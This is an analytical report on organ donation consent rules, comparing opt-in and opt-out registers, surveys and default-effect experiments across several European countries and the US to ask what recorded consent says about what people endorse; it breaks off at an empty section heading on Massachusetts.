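# Default effects in organ donation: what opt-out consent shows about what people endorse

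## How organ donation consent works and what a default decides

In organ donation, one person gives an organ for transplant into another. Donors may be living, in which case they usually give a kidney, or deceased. In most countries, patients who need organs far outnumber donors. Germany had 985 deceased donors in 2025 and 8,199 patients on its waiting list, according to *Einführung der Widerspruchslösung bei der Organspende* (2026), a summary by the Bundestag, Germany's federal parliament, of two bills then before it. Since countries differ in size, researchers usually compare them by deceased donors per million population (pmp). Germany, with somewhat more than 80 million inhabitants, had about 12 pmp.

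Many people die without having told anyone or written down whether they want to donate their organs, so every country needs a default, which is the outcome that applies to a person who does nothing. A minority of people are on the register in countries where they must sign up to donate, while nearly everyone counts as a donor in countries where they must object. The same population can look reluctant under one rule and almost unanimous under the other, and it is far from obvious which result, if either, shows what people approve of.

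### Opt-in, opt-out and active choice

Under opt-in, or explicit consent, people are registered as donors only if they say yes. Under opt-out, or presumed (sometimes "deemed") consent, every eligible adult counts as a donor unless they object. Ireland's opt-out scheme, in force since June 2025, excludes people who are under 18, have lived in the country for less than a year or may have lacked the mental capacity to opt out, according to The Irish Times' *Almost 300 people per day on average are opting out*. The scheme covers only the heart, lungs, liver, pancreas and kidneys. Relatives must still consent to the donation of other organs and tissue.

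Opt-out systems can be soft or hard. Relatives can stop a donation the dead person never objected to under a soft system, but not under a hard one. Active choice has no default. For example, people applying for a driving licence may have to tick yes or no to donation before their application goes through.

Consent systems are usually summarized by their effective consent rate, the share of people counted as consenting. Under opt-in these are the people who signed up, and under opt-out they are the people who did not object. Suppose that of a hundred adults, thirty would sign up under opt-in, ten would object under opt-out, and sixty would do nothing under either rule. The effective consent rate is then 30% under opt-in and 90% under opt-out, although no one's wishes differ between the two. If *y* is the share who would act to say yes and *n* the share who would act to say no, the opt-in rate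 is *y*, the opt-out rate is 1 − *n*, and the gap between them is 1 − *y* − *n*, the share who do nothing. This assumes that the rule itself changes no one's mind, which may well be false. Still, an opt-out rate is high whenever few people object, whatever their reasons for not objecting, so taken alone it is weak evidence of support.

Presumed consent does not apply to living donation. The Irish act that introduced opt-out also lets a person give a kidney to a stranger on the waiting list, but the donor has to volunteer.

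### From a death in hospital to a donation

A person's donor status matters only if several other things happen, and most of them have nothing to do with consent.

Organs deteriorate quickly without blood flow, so deceased donors have nearly always died in hospital, usually on a ventilator in intensive care. The Bundestag's *Emotionale Aussprache über Widerspruchslösung bei der Organspende* (2026), an account of a September debate, notes that doctors in Germany must first establish brain death, the irreversible loss of brain function while machines keep the blood circulating. Many other countries also accept donation after circulatory death, in which doctors wait for the heart to stop. Most people die in circumstances that allow neither, so what a donor register records about them makes no difference.

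Someone in the intensive care unit then has to recognise a possible donor and call in the transplant coordinators. *Langersehnte Widerspruchsregelung für die Organspende in Sicht*, a statement from the Swiss organ allocation body Swisstransplant, measures performance by the number of donors per hundred relevant deaths in intensive care. On that measure, Switzerland has improved markedly since 2014 under opt-in. The measure is rough because it rises with consent as well as with better identification. However, Swisstransplant credits hospital staff and well-organised intensive care with finding the donors, and describes the consent rate as disappointingly low.

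Next, staff look for anything the dead person left on record, such as an entry in a national register (Germany opened one in March 2024), a donor card or an advance directive. A recorded yes or no has the same effect under opt-in and opt-out. If staff find nothing, the default applies, and they treat the person as not having consented under opt-in and as a donor under opt-out.

Even then, the decision is seldom final, because in most countries staff talk to the family next, under both opt-in and opt-out. Relatives often do not know what the dead person wanted, and according to Swisstransplant, they then often refuse. If the answer is yes, doctors test the organs, the allocation body looks for matching recipients and surgeons remove the organs. This requires operating theatres, trained teams and money. Sven Lehmann, a Green member of the Bundestag who opposes opt-out, attributed Spain's rise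 in donation to better-equipped recovery hospitals and better communication with the public. His explanation has to be checked against studies of donation rates, but a default does not itself change hospital equipment or public communication.

The default rarely settles the outcome by itself, according to researchers writing in The Conversation. Under both opt-in and opt-out rules, doctors follow any wish the dead person expressed. If the person expressed no preference, the two rules would lead to opposite outcomes, but doctors typically ask the family and follow its decision. The default then decides only if the person has no relatives, doctors cannot find them in time, or they cannot reach a decision. Such cases made up less than 5% of the total in data from more than twenty countries, and 0 to 2% of potential donors in Germany, Denmark, Finland, Spain and the United Kingdom.

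This figure does not measure the default's whole influence, because the researchers counted only the cases in which no relative had an answer. A default could also affect the relatives, who may take the absence of an objection as a hint. The researchers acknowledge that a change of law can bring press coverage that reduces the number of people and families who object. Their figure also depends on doctors deferring to families, which a large group of legislators in Germany is trying to change.

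### The law in late 2026

Europe has been moving towards opt-out. The Conversation lists Greece, Iceland, the Netherlands, Switzerland and the United Kingdom among the countries that have recently changed their laws. Austria has had opt-out for much longer. A speaker in its parliament, the Nationalrat (2026), said in May that the country had deliberately chosen the rule again in 2012. Opt-out systems differ considerably, most of all in what relatives can do.

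Wales introduced opt-out consent in December 2015, the first part of the United Kingdom to do so, and England followed in May 2020. Both systems are soft. The law deems an adult who recorded no decision to have consented, but nurses consult the family, and in practice a donation does not go ahead against the family's wishes. Ireland gives relatives at least as much say. A spokeswoman for its Health Service Executive told The Irish Times that staff always consult the next of kin and that the donation does not proceed without their consent. Taken literally, this makes the relatives' consent decisive, and the dead person's presumed consent has no effect if they refuse.

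The Netherlands has had automatic registration since July 2020. The authorities write to every adult resident, who can record a yes, a no, or a wish to leave the decision to relatives or a named person. Anyone who has not replied after a reminder is registered as having "no objection", and can change that entry while alive. Elsewhere, a person who does nothing usually has no entry, and the law determines after death whether they are treated as having consented. Dutch relatives can prevent the donation if they make a plausible case that the dead person did not want it.

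Switzerland only partly belongs on The Conversation's list, because voters accepted opt-out in 2022 but it has yet to take effect. Swisstransplant expects a new register in the first quarter of 2027 and the new rule in the third, though the register's date depends on when the state's electronic identity card becomes available. Relatives will be able to object if they know or suspect that the dead person would have opposed donation. On paper, this is a narrower power than Irish relatives have, because the objection must be based on the dead person's wishes. It is unclear how well a hospital could distinguish such a suspicion from the relatives' own reluctance.

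Germany still has opt-in consent. Doctors may remove organs only if the dead person or the next of kin consented (Deutschlandfunk, *Abgeordnete legen Antrag für Widerspruchsregelung bei Organspende vor*, 2026). The bill that Dittmar, Connemann and colleagues (2026) put forward in August, with the support of 254 members from four parliamentary groups, would treat anyone who had consented or had not expressly objected as a possible donor. Staff would check the register and ask the closest relative about any declaration they knew of. Relatives would decide only if the dead person was a minor who had left no declaration. The bill would forbid removing organs from anyone who left no declaration and had been unable to consent for at least a year before death. The Bundesrat, which represents the German states, has submitted its own opt-out bill, and 58 members of the Bundestag have tabled a motion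 that would keep donation voluntary and try to raise registration instead.

On paper the 254 members are proposing hard opt-out, although the label may sound harsher than the text. A daughter could still stop the donation by reporting that her father had told her he did not want to donate, but not because she herself was against it. If hospitals followed the text, the default would decide every case in which a capable adult had left no known wish, and the figure of under 2% would no longer describe Germany. In practice, German doctors might not recover organs over the protests of a grieving family.

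The Bundestag rejected an earlier opt-out bill in January 2020. The Bundestag's *Organspende* (2026) records the first reading of the new bills on 24 September 2026 and a health committee hearing with patients and experts on 4 November. The final vote was still pending on 1 December, when Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Bundestag soll bald über neue Organspende-Regeln entscheiden* (2026) reported that parliament would decide soon. *Organentnahme ohne ausdrückliches Ja*, from F-News, a partisan site critical of the bill, puts the vote on 9 December and gives the 2020 result as 379 to 292.

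### What an entry in the register might express

Being listed as a donor on a register is at least an administrative status that affects how the hospital may treat a person after death. The Dutch resident who never answered the letters got that status by default. According to a plain-language guide from the Bundestag, people in opt-out countries, too, may not think much about organ donation, or may forget to object.

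The entry might also express a preference for having the organs used. A preference can be weak, and people can have one for years without recording it. Michael Kellner, a Green member who supports the German bill, told the Bundestag that a personal experience had moved him to fill in a donor card, and that without it he might never have decided. Before that experience, he would have counted as a donor under an opt-out system but not under an opt-in one, though his views would have been the same under either.

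Permission is a separate matter, because giving it means authorising other people to do to one's body what they would otherwise have no right to do. A man may like the idea of his kidneys being useful without ever having authorised anyone to take them, and another may not care either way but give permission because his wife asked him to. German legislators argue mostly about permission. Lehmann insisted that silence must not automatically become consent. Sabine Dittmar, the Social Democrat listed first among the bill's sponsors, conceded that silence does not count as consent but replied that "silence is also not a refusal". Both statements can be true, since a person who stays silent has recorded no answer.

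Finally, and most ambitiously, someone might read the entry as a moral verdict, a judgement that an act or a rule is right, permissible or wrong. But people can think donation is admirable and still refuse to donate out of dread, and others sign up without thinking of it as a moral question. Judging donation is also different from judging the law that governs it. Lehmann said it was beyond dispute that Germany urgently needs more donors, but he opposes opt-out. If the bill passes and he neglects to object, he will count as a donor under a rule he argued against in parliament.

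In this report, endorsement means approval that a person holds for reasons and would keep after considering the matter. Someone can endorse a preference, a permission or a moral verdict. A person who does not object to donation may or may not endorse it. dpa-AFX's *Abgeordnete debattieren über Organspende-Regeln*, a news agency report on an earlier debate in 2026, reports that the Christian Democrat Klaus-Peter Willsch warned that no one should become a donor merely for not knowing that he had to object. In the same debate, the Social Democrat Helge Lindh pointed to people who speak little German, who are mentally ill or who have cognitive difficulties, and argued for a right not to decide. Supporters of opt-out hope that the new rule would lead everyone to consider donation at least once. Silence would then be better evidence of what people think, but the rule does not guarantee that they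 will consider the question.

Value extrapolation means working out what people would approve of on reflection from what they now choose and say. The term is used in discussions of how an AI system might act on human values, but a legislator who defends presumed consent on the ground that most people would agree if asked is attempting the same thing. Both start from recorded choices, and donor registers are difficult evidence because the recorded choice depends so heavily on what the law takes silence to mean. If changing the form changes whether people consent, their recorded choices may show nothing about what they approve of, or only that few mind enough to object, or something about what they would say if they had to think about it.

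## Registers, surveys and votes: who is counted as consenting

Much of the interest in defaults and organ donation goes back to a 2003 comparison of European registers. Two researchers at Columbia University collected effective consent rates for eleven countries, partly from an earlier survey and partly from the central registries. The four opt-in countries had rates of 4.25% (Denmark), 12% (Germany), 17.17% (the United Kingdom) and 27.5% (the Netherlands). The seven opt-out countries had rates of 85.9% (Sweden), 98% (Belgium), 99.5% (Poland), 99.64% (Portugal), 99.91% (France), 99.97% (Hungary) and 99.98% (Austria). The lowest opt-out rate was nearly sixty percentage points above the highest opt-in rate.

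The opt-out figures count people who had not objected, so the Austrian figure shows only that about two people in ten thousand had registered an objection. In all eleven countries, most people kept the default. Even in the Netherlands, where the largest share departed from it, 72.5% had not signed up as donors.

The comparison still suggests that many people lacked firm wishes about donation or didn't find it easy to record them. Otherwise, the rates would have been similar under both rules, because willing Danes would have signed up and unwilling Austrians would have objected. It is hard to believe that Swedes were twenty times as willing to donate as their Danish neighbours. But the rule doesn't explain all the differences between countries. Sweden and Austria both had opt-out, yet Swedes were about seven hundred times as likely to have objected. Opinion may have differed, or Swedes may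 have come across the chance to object more often.

The Netherlands and every part of the United Kingdom have since moved to opt-out, so researchers can compare the same registers before and after the change.

### The English and Dutch registers after the switch

By 31 March 2025, 22,858,818 people in England (39.6% of the population) had opted in and 2,292,244 (4.0%) had opted out, according to the *Opt Out Legislation Summary Report* (2025) from NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs the British register. The psychologist Eamonn Ferguson gives similar shares, 39% and 4.3%, and puts the remaining 56.7% under deemed consent.

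This remainder is too large because NHS Blood and Transplant divides by the whole population, including children, whereas English law deems consent only for adults. If a fifth of England's 57.7 million people are under 18, and few of them are on the register, then about half of adults have opted in, 5% have opted out and 45% have recorded nothing. This calculation is rough, but adults who have recorded nothing are probably a very large minority in England.

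England's effective consent rate is now about 95%, against 17.17% for the United Kingdom in 2003. Part of the rise comes from more people opting in. By March 2026, 28,794,504 people across the United Kingdom had done so, or 43% of the population, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Organ Donation and Transplantation Activity Data* (2026). Most of them did not need an opt-out law to persuade them, since the register already held 26 million opt-ins in March 2020, two months before the English law took effect, up from 21.1 million in 2015 (NHS Blood and Transplant, *NHS Organ Donor Register*). The rest of the rise, from 43% to about 95%, comes from treating people who have recorded no decision as having consented.

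First-time opt-ins have since fallen by 27%, from 1 million in 2019/20 to 727,000 in 2024/25, according to a board paper from NHS Blood and Transplant (2025). The organisation attributes the fall to the end of recruitment through GPs and the pharmacy chain Boots, and adds that the change of law in England "may have caused apathy with the public". It does not estimate how much each contributed. If apathy did contribute, some people did not register because the law had made it seem unnecessary, so the number of explicit opt-ins depends partly on the default.

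Explicit entries also show which organs and tissues people are willing to donate. NHS Blood and Transplant found that at the end of March 2024, 81% of people on the British opt-in register were willing to donate every organ and tissue listed, while 9.5% had excluded their corneas and only 0.8% their kidneys. Someone who has never filled in the form may also not want to donate their corneas, but has had no occasion to say so.

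On 1 January 2026, 34% of Dutch adults had said yes in the donor register, 31% had said no, 11% had left the decision to a relative or someone else, and 25% had not replied and so were recorded as having "no objection". Blik op Nieuws' *Meer mensen als ‘geen bezwaar tegen orgaandonatie’ in Donorregister, vooral jongeren* reports these figures from CBS, the national statistics office, which counts the "yes" and "no objection" groups as registered donors, for a total of 8.2 million people, or 58% of adults. The 2003 method of counting everyone who has not objected would give 69%. That higher figure includes the people who left the decision to someone else, and it is debatable whether they have consented to anything.

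CBS's *Over 4 million people withhold consent for organ donation* reports that 49% of adults had recorded a choice by 1 January 2020, before the law of July 2020. The register then held 3.8 million yeses and 2.3 million noes, and 0.8 million people had left the decision to someone else. The yeses came to about 27% of all adults, almost exactly the Dutch rate in the 2003 comparison. Two decades of campaigning under opt-in had apparently not changed that rate.

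By January 2022 the register held 4.8 million yeses, 4.4 million noes and 3.3 million people who had not answered. The share of adults whom the Dutch authorities count as donors had roughly doubled, from about 27% to 58%, but only about seven points of that rise came from people saying yes. The rest came from counting people who had not answered. Over the same period the share of adults who refuse also nearly doubled, from about 16% to 31%.

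### Why nine in ten say yes in one register and half in another

One way to deal with silence is to count only the people who answered yes or no. About 91% of them said yes in England, and about 52% in the Netherlands. If their answers were a good guide to what everyone thinks, the English would overwhelmingly favour donation and the Dutch would be almost evenly divided.

Two other registers help to explain the gap. Germany's voluntary online register, which opened under opt-in, held about 515,000 valid declarations in March 2026. Deutschlandfunk reported that more than 82% were an unrestricted yes and 8.5% an objection, while the rest set conditions or named someone to decide. The Dutch register of January 2020 shows what people had recorded before the Netherlands changed its rule.

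| Register | Yes | No | Yes as a share of yes and no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, March 2026 | 82% of entries | 8.5% of entries | about 91% |
| England, March 2025 | 22.9 million | 2.3 million | about 91% |
| Netherlands, January 2020 | 3.8 million | 2.3 million | about 62% |
| Netherlands, January 2026 | 4.76 million | 4.4 million | about 52% |

The German register covers well under 1% of the population. It is a poor sample of German opinion, since the people who log on to a government portal to register a decision are mostly people who want to donate. The English register is far bigger, but it grew in a similar way. Campaigns asked people to opt in, and until the rule changed, people in England who did not want to donate could stay off the register. In 2023–24, 87% of new British opt-ins came through the driving licence agency, according to NHS Blood and Transplant. No comparable channel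 collected refusals. In March 2016, the British register held 0.18 million refusals and 22.5 million opt-ins.

The Dutch register was meant to hold refusals as well as consents from its start in 1998, and the government launched it by mailing more than 12 million letters in a country of 15.8 million people. From 2020, the government wrote to every adult again, with a reminder, and this time not answering had a consequence. Asking everyone brings in people who would never have looked for a form, and some of them do not want to donate.

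The change of rule also altered who had a reason to answer. Under opt-in, willing people have to act and unwilling people mostly don't, while under opt-out the reverse is true. The share of yeses should therefore overstate support for donation in a register built under opt-in and understate it among people who respond to an opt-out law. The Dutch figures fit this pattern. Between January 2020 and January 2024 the register gained about 1 million yeses and 2 million noes, so only a third of the net additions were yeses, compared with 62% of the entries already there. It is unlikely that Dutch opinion happened to turn so sharply against donation just as the letters arrived.

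It is harder to tell how much of this came from the letters and how much from the new default, because the Dutch introduced both together. People who were against donation but had never registered an objection might have answered any letter. Others may have refused because silence would now count as "no objection", and the register records both groups' refusals in the same way.

Differences between the populations also explain some of the gap. Among Dutch adults who had recorded a choice by 2024, CBS found that 34% of those of Dutch origin refused, compared with 64% of those of non-Dutch origin. Refusals reached 89% among people of Turkish origin and 96% among people of Moroccan origin. In some municipalities a quarter of recorded choices were refusals, and in Rotterdam 57% were. Opt-out rates vary within the United Kingdom too. In 2024, 6.7% of Londoners had opted out, compared with 2.0%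 of people in the South West. But population differences cannot explain the whole gap between the two countries, because even among adults of Dutch origin, the refusal rate is more than three times the rate of about 9% among English people who have recorded a choice.

So neither 91% nor 52% measures how many people want to donate. The Dutch question was more even-handed because the authorities put it to everybody, and the result makes the British 4% look like a poor guide to how many people would refuse if asked. However, the Dutch authorities also announced that they would treat no answer as no objection, which gave refusers more reason to reply than supporters had.

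### Who stays silent

In the Netherlands, young adults are much less likely than older people to have registered a choice about donation. According to Metro's *CBS* (2026), a newspaper report on the latest statistics, 43.1% of people aged 18 to 25 had recorded no choice at the beginning of 2026, up from 36.4% in 2022. Among people over 75, the share was 13.9%. If silence meant contentment with donating, young adults would have to be about three times as content as people over 75. It seems more likely that many of them have not thought about it yet or have set the government's letter aside.

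British figures support the same conclusion. According to NHS Blood and Transplant, people aged 16 to 20 made up 30.7% of new opt-ins in 2023–24, more than any other age group. Many people apply for their first driving licence at that age, and the licence agency supplies most of the new entries. British teenagers are asked to register when they apply for a licence, and are probably not much keener on donation than Dutch teenagers.

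The share of adults who have recorded no choice can be the same in very different places. Metro reports that it is about a third in both Amsterdam and Urk, a small, strictly Protestant fishing town. The same attitude may not explain both figures.

CBS found that between January 2022 and January 2024, nearly 35,000 people moved from "no objection" to a refusal and 16,000 to a yes, so more than two thirds of those who chose one or the other refused. Some people listed under "no objection" therefore did have one, or formed one once they looked. We can't infer that most silent people are opposed, because the movers made up only about 1.5% of the 3.3 million silent adults, and those who want to donate had little reason to move when the register already lists them as donors.

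The Dutch do not enter people under 18 in the register automatically, but they can record a choice from the age of 12. At the beginning of 2026 about 5,000 had done so, down from about 15,000 in 2022. Some 3,600 of them refused and just over 1,000 said yes, Metro reports. The group is tiny, and anyone who takes the trouble to register at fifteen presumably feels strongly, so it would be unwise to treat these teenagers as typical. The same is true of the half a million Germans in the online register.

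### Approval in surveys and names on a register

Surveys avoid some of these difficulties because supporters and opponents answer the same question, with no default. They usually show far more support than opt-in registers do. The *2025 National Survey of Organ Donation Attitudes and Practices*, from HRSA, the federal agency that oversees transplantation, found that 93% of US adults support organ donation. The figure was 90% in 2019, when only about half of adults had signed up.

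Some 40% of Americans approved of donation in surveys but had not registered as donors. They may not all have wanted to donate, because people can support donation without wanting to donate themselves, and approving of it in a survey commits them to nothing. A switch to opt-out might therefore not simply put their wishes into effect.

Changes over time give another reason not to treat the gap between approval and registration as a count of people who want to donate but haven't recorded it. In a 1993 poll, 85% of Americans approved of donation and 28% had signed a donor card. By 2019, approval had risen by five percentage points and sign-ups by more than twenty. The two questions about signing up may not have been identical, but a difference of that size suggests that registration depends on much more than approval, such as how often people are asked to register. Some attitudes have changed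 too. HRSA found that the share of Americans who said a payment to the family would make them or their relatives more likely to donate rose from 12% in 1993 to about 40% in 2025.

A narrower question gives a much smaller gap than the 40% that the general American question suggests. Felder and Abbasi (2025), in *Does opt-out legislation crowd out living organ donations?*, cite a representative German survey in which 17% of respondents preferred to donate but had not formally said so. They also cite an older American study in which 12.8% of the population had a weak preference for donation. Opt-in plainly goes wrong for these groups, because it treats them as not having consented to something they want.

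Felder and Abbasi use a model from the economists Abadie and Gay to explain why such people stay off the register. Let *v* be what a person gains from having their organs donated, which is negative for someone who would rather not donate, and let *c* be the burden of recording a wish, in time or discomfort. *F*(*v*) is the share of the population whose gain is at most *v*. Under opt-in, only people with a gain above *c* find it worth signing up, and their share is 1 − *F*(*c*). People with a gain between 0 and *c* would like to donate but do not register, and their share is *F*(*c*) − *F*(0). The 17% of Germans are presumably in this group.

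Opt-out has the same problem in reverse. People whose gain is below −*c* object, a share of *F*(−*c*). Those with a gain between −*c* and 0 would rather not donate, but not strongly enough to fill in a form, so the law treats them as donors. Their share is *F*(0) − *F*(−*c*). Switching from opt-in to opt-out raises the consent rate by *F*(*c*) − *F*(−*c*), which includes both weak supporters and weak opponents. If Germany adopted opt-out, it would count the 17% correctly, but it would also count everyone else who had said nothing as a donor, whatever they felt.

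The model shows how the default can change the consent rate a lot even when everybody knows what they want. In the model, nobody bothers to record a wish that the default already grants. Yet 2.3 million Dutch adults had recorded a refusal by January 2020, under opt-in, and hundreds of thousands of people in the United Kingdom still opt in every year. The model leaves out a good reason to register: an entry also tells relatives what the person wanted. The Brussels Times' *Number of prospective organ donors at record high* quotes a Belgian transplant expert who urges people to register even though the law already counts them as donors, so that their families do not have to decide at a very emotional time.

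A more serious problem is that the model gives everyone a value of *v*, which many people may not have. When Virginia required people to answer the donation question, about 24% of the first million said they were undecided. Undecided people do not have even a weak preference for opt-in to overlook or opt-out to override, so changing the default does not correct a mistake about what they want.

### Whether people know the rule

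Silence under opt-out can express a person's view only if that person knows how the law will treat it. Before the Dutch law took effect, DutchNews.nl (2018) assured readers that nobody would become a donor unknowingly. But the Dutch authorities rely on letters to inform people, and people do not always read official letters.

According to Welingelichte Kringen's *Transplantatiestichting blij met groei potentiële donoren*, a spokeswoman for the Dutch transplant foundation said that 81% of Dutch people know they will automatically become registered donors if they do nothing. She inferred that they feel no need to change this.

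The 81% figure does not fully support her inference, because it covers Dutch people in general, most of whom have recorded a choice, while her inference is about the quarter who have not. The share of that quarter who do not know the rule could be anywhere from zero to about three quarters, the maximum if it included all the 19% who do not know the rule. Ignorance of the rule is probably more common in this group than among everyone else, because the letters explain the rule and people who replied are more likely to have read them. Those in the group who do know the rule may have put off deciding.

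The Netherlands is also a favourable case because it sends personal letters and its reform is recent enough for most adults to remember. Awareness of the rule could well be lower in a country that adopted opt-out decades ago and does not write to each resident. The Austrian rate of 99.98% in the 2003 comparison does not show how many Austrians knew about their right to object.

### Objections and votes as verdicts on the rule

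Registering an objection takes deliberate action, but the entry doesn't clearly show what the person objected to. The timing of objections in Ireland shows how much they depend on public attention. The Irish Times reported that 58,482 people opted out between 17 June 2025, when the law took effect, and the end of the year. Almost 40,000 of them did so in the first ten days, or about 4,000 a day. After that, the pace fell to about 100 a day.

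The total is about 1.5% of Ireland's roughly four million adults, so by the usual method more than 98% of adults consent, minus the people the scheme excludes. Most of those who opted out in the first ten days had probably held some view for longer than that, and acted when news coverage prompted them. Others who disliked the idea may have missed the coverage or meant to opt out later, and the count at the end of June would not include them.

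British objections also rose before the English law began. The register held 0.64 million objections in March 2019, 1.5 million in March 2020 and 2.03 million a year later, according to NHS Blood and Transplant. They have risen sharply again without any new opt-out law. The total grew by about 115,000 in the year to March 2025 and by about 257,000 the following year, to 2.94 million. The Scottish Government's *Scottish Donation and Transplant Group written update* (2025) reported just over 52,000 opt-outs in the first quarter of the reporting year, 122% more than a year earlier, and attributed the increase to negative stories in the press and on social media.

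If hostile stories can more than double the yearly number of objections while the default stays the same, then objections are no more reliable than silence as a record of settled wishes. Some objectors may have learned of a good reason to object, while others may have reacted to a false claim. Ferguson describes a third possibility, that to some people opt-out makes a gift look like theft by the state. Such a person might gladly have signed up under opt-in, but opts out because he resents the presumption. A register has no separate option for people who would donate but reject the rule, so he is recorded as refusing to donate.

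Counting objections would also miss opponents of presumed consent who, as Lehmann might in Germany, never record an objection of their own.

Brazil repealed its presumed consent law, and Chile amended its own. These changes suggest that the rule can be hard to sustain politically, but legislators respond to doctors, organised groups and administrative problems as well as to public opinion, so a repeal does not show how many citizens wanted it.

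A referendum is better evidence on this point because people vote on the rule itself. Swiss voters accepted opt-out in May 2022. Each voter had to choose yes or no, and officials did not count people who stayed at home as supporters. The result suggests that the rule has public backing in Switzerland, at least among people who vote, and no register could have provided that evidence. But the result is weak evidence of what voters want done with their own organs. A Swiss woman could consistently vote for opt-out because she thinks it will save lives and then record an objection as soon as the new register opens.

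## Experiments that change how the donation question is asked

Countries with different donor registers also differ in religion, publicity, hospital care and much else, so comparing their registers cannot isolate the effect of the default. An experiment can come closer by randomly assigning people to see one of two or three forms of the same question and comparing their answers. If the groups are large enough, a sizeable difference between their answers must come from the form of the question.

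### Moving to an imaginary state

Johnson and Goldstein, the two Columbia researchers who compared the European registers in 2003, also ran the best-known experiment of this kind. In the experiment, described in *Defaults and Donation Decisions* (2004), 161 people online imagined that they had just moved to a new state. One group read that the default there was not to be a donor, another that the default was to be one, and both could confirm or change that status. A third group had to choose with no default. The share who agreed to donate was 42% under opt-in, 82% under opt-out and 79% with no default.

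Participants could change their status with one mouse click, so paperwork cannot explain the 40-point gap. They also all saw the question, whereas someone who has not recorded a choice on a national register may never have seen it.

The groups were small, however. Kessler and Roth (2025), in *Increasing Organ Donor Registration as a Means to Increase Transplantation*, report numbers they obtained from Johnson and Goldstein, with 54 people under opt-in and 46 with no default, which leaves 61 under opt-out. The 37-point gap between opt-in and no default is very unlikely to be due to chance, but its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 19 to 55 points. The similarity between opt-out and no default is also uncertain, because the data are compatible with opt-out being anywhere from 12 points behind to 18 points ahead.

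The participants came from online bulletin boards and did not represent the population. More importantly, their answers had no effect on their donor status, whether they clicked "yes" or left the default alone.

Johnson and Goldstein nevertheless used the 79% as an estimate of how many people intend to be donors. By that estimate, opt-in leaves out many willing donors, and opt-out wrongly includes at most about a fifth of the population. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of their article, which argues that many people have no settled preference about donation and construct one when asked. If so, the question also partly shapes the answer people give when there is no default, and it is not obvious why that answer should count as their real intention. Their experiment also accepted only two answers, so it could not have detected undecided people like those in Virginia.

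### Dutch and British versions

van Dalen and Henkens (2014), in *Comparing the effects of defaults in organ donation systems*, put hypothetical choices to a much larger sample, 2,069 people in the Netherlands, in May 2011. The country still had opt-in. Opt-out and a compulsory choice both produced more donors than opt-in, as in the American experiment.

The Dutch participants who saw a default could also answer "I don't know", and the size of the effect depends heavily on how one counts those answers. In their review *Does changing defaults save lives?*, Steffel, Williams and Tannenbaum (2019) report that the consent rate was 64% higher under opt-out than under opt-in if undecided participants were given the default, as they would be on a real register, but only 24% higher if they were left out. (These are relative differences. By the same measure, Johnson and Goldstein's 82% is 95% higher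 than their 42%.) Much of the Dutch effect therefore came from participants who answered "I don't know".

Steffel and her co-authors also describe an experiment by Li, Hawley and Schnier (2013), in which 270 students at Georgia State University made consent decisions for money over thirty rounds. Consent was 93% higher under opt-out. But participants paid a penalty for switching away from the default, which gave them a reason unrelated to donation to keep it.

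Moseley and Stoker (2015), in *Putting public policy defaults to the test*, tried to observe what people would do as well as what they said. In May 2010 they surveyed 4,005 British adults who were not on the donor register. The invitation mentioned only health, to avoid attracting people with strong opinions on donation. At the end, participants could go to the official website to join the register. A third had to tick an empty box to be taken there, a third had to untick a box to avoid it, and a third had to answer yes or no before they could submit the survey.

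With the empty box (opt-in), 15% went to the website, compared with 23% with the ticked box (opt-out) and 20% with the yes/no question. Both alternatives did significantly better than opt-in, but the difference between them was not statistically significant. Over the next two months, four people from the opt-in group registered, seven from the opt-out group and nine from the yes/no group, according to NHS Blood and Transplant.

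761 people went to the website and 20 joined the register. Moseley and Stoker attribute the low number to the online form participants still had to complete, and think many more would have registered if the box had registered them directly. That is plausible, but it also means that most people who said yes were not committed enough to complete the form. People who had ticked the empty box themselves were no more likely to finish than people who had left the tick in place (4 of 196 against 7 of 300), though the numbers are far too small for a real comparison.

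The default in this experiment also determined only whether someone saw a web page. Nobody became a donor by leaving the box alone, so the experiment did not test opt-out registration. The default's effect was eight points, much smaller than the 40 points in the American experiment, for several possible reasons. The British participants knew that a real decision came next. They had also just answered questions about donation, and Moseley and Stoker suspect that thinking about the subject weakened the default's effect. People already on the register could not take part, which left a more sceptical group.

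One of those earlier questions was about the rules themselves. About 63% were in favour of making everyone answer yes or no, 53% of assuming that people are not donors unless they sign up, and 42% of registering everyone automatically and letting them opt out. Almost as many, 41%, were against automatic registration. It was the least popular of the three rules, although its default sent the most people to the website.

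### How large default effects usually are

Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, including Johnson, pooled 58 comparisons of opt-in with opt-out in *When and why defaults influence decisions* (2019). The comparisons covered 73,675 people and a range of consumer, environmental and health decisions. Making an option the default raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations on average. In the 38 comparisons with a yes-or-no outcome, the increase was about 27 percentage points, so the effect in the original donor experiment was unusually large.

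The effects varied widely around the average. Of the 58 comparisons, 46 showed a significant positive effect, ten showed none and two showed that opt-out reduced uptake. Jachimowicz and colleagues estimated that 98% of the variation reflected differences between studies rather than sampling error. Defaults had larger effects on consumer choices and probably smaller ones on environmental choices, but these categories explained little of the variation. In the experiments reported in *The Limits of Defaults* (White and colleagues, 2021), the advantage of a default was trivial or absent at longer decision times. A policymaker who expects 27 points from a new default could therefore greatly overestimate or underestimate its effect.

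Published averages can also be too high because journals prefer studies that find an effect. Jachimowicz and colleagues looked for signs of this and found, if anything, a shortage of studies with large effects. Adding estimates for the eight results that seemed to be missing raised their average to 0.80. They advise caution because these tests can mislead when results vary this much between studies.

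The dispute is sharper over nudges in general, meaning changes to how a choice is presented that leave the options unchanged. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) reviews two reanalyses of a large meta-analysis. Both put the average effect near zero after correcting for selective publication, one of them at 0.04 standard deviations. The review objects to treating that average as the main finding. The research blog Data Colada goes further and calls both the original and corrected averages meaningless, because the studies measure such different things. Collins's *How big is the effect of a nudge?* raises the same doubt about combining the studies, and notes that Johnson and Goldstein's donor experiment is one of them. This objection seems right, because an average across all nudges, whether high or near zero, would not show how much a default affects donor registration.

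*RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) avoids part of the problem because it covers every trial run by two of the largest American nudge units, teams that test such changes for governments, including the trials with disappointing results. Across 126 trials and 23 million people, the average nudge raised uptake by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in a sample of trials from academic journals. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the difference to selective publication, made worse by small studies, and most of the rest to differences between the nudges. Both figures average over many kinds of nudge, so we can't use their ratio to scale down the 40 points. The gap between them is still a good reason to want an experiment on donation in which people's answers have real consequences.

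### Real donor status in Massachusetts

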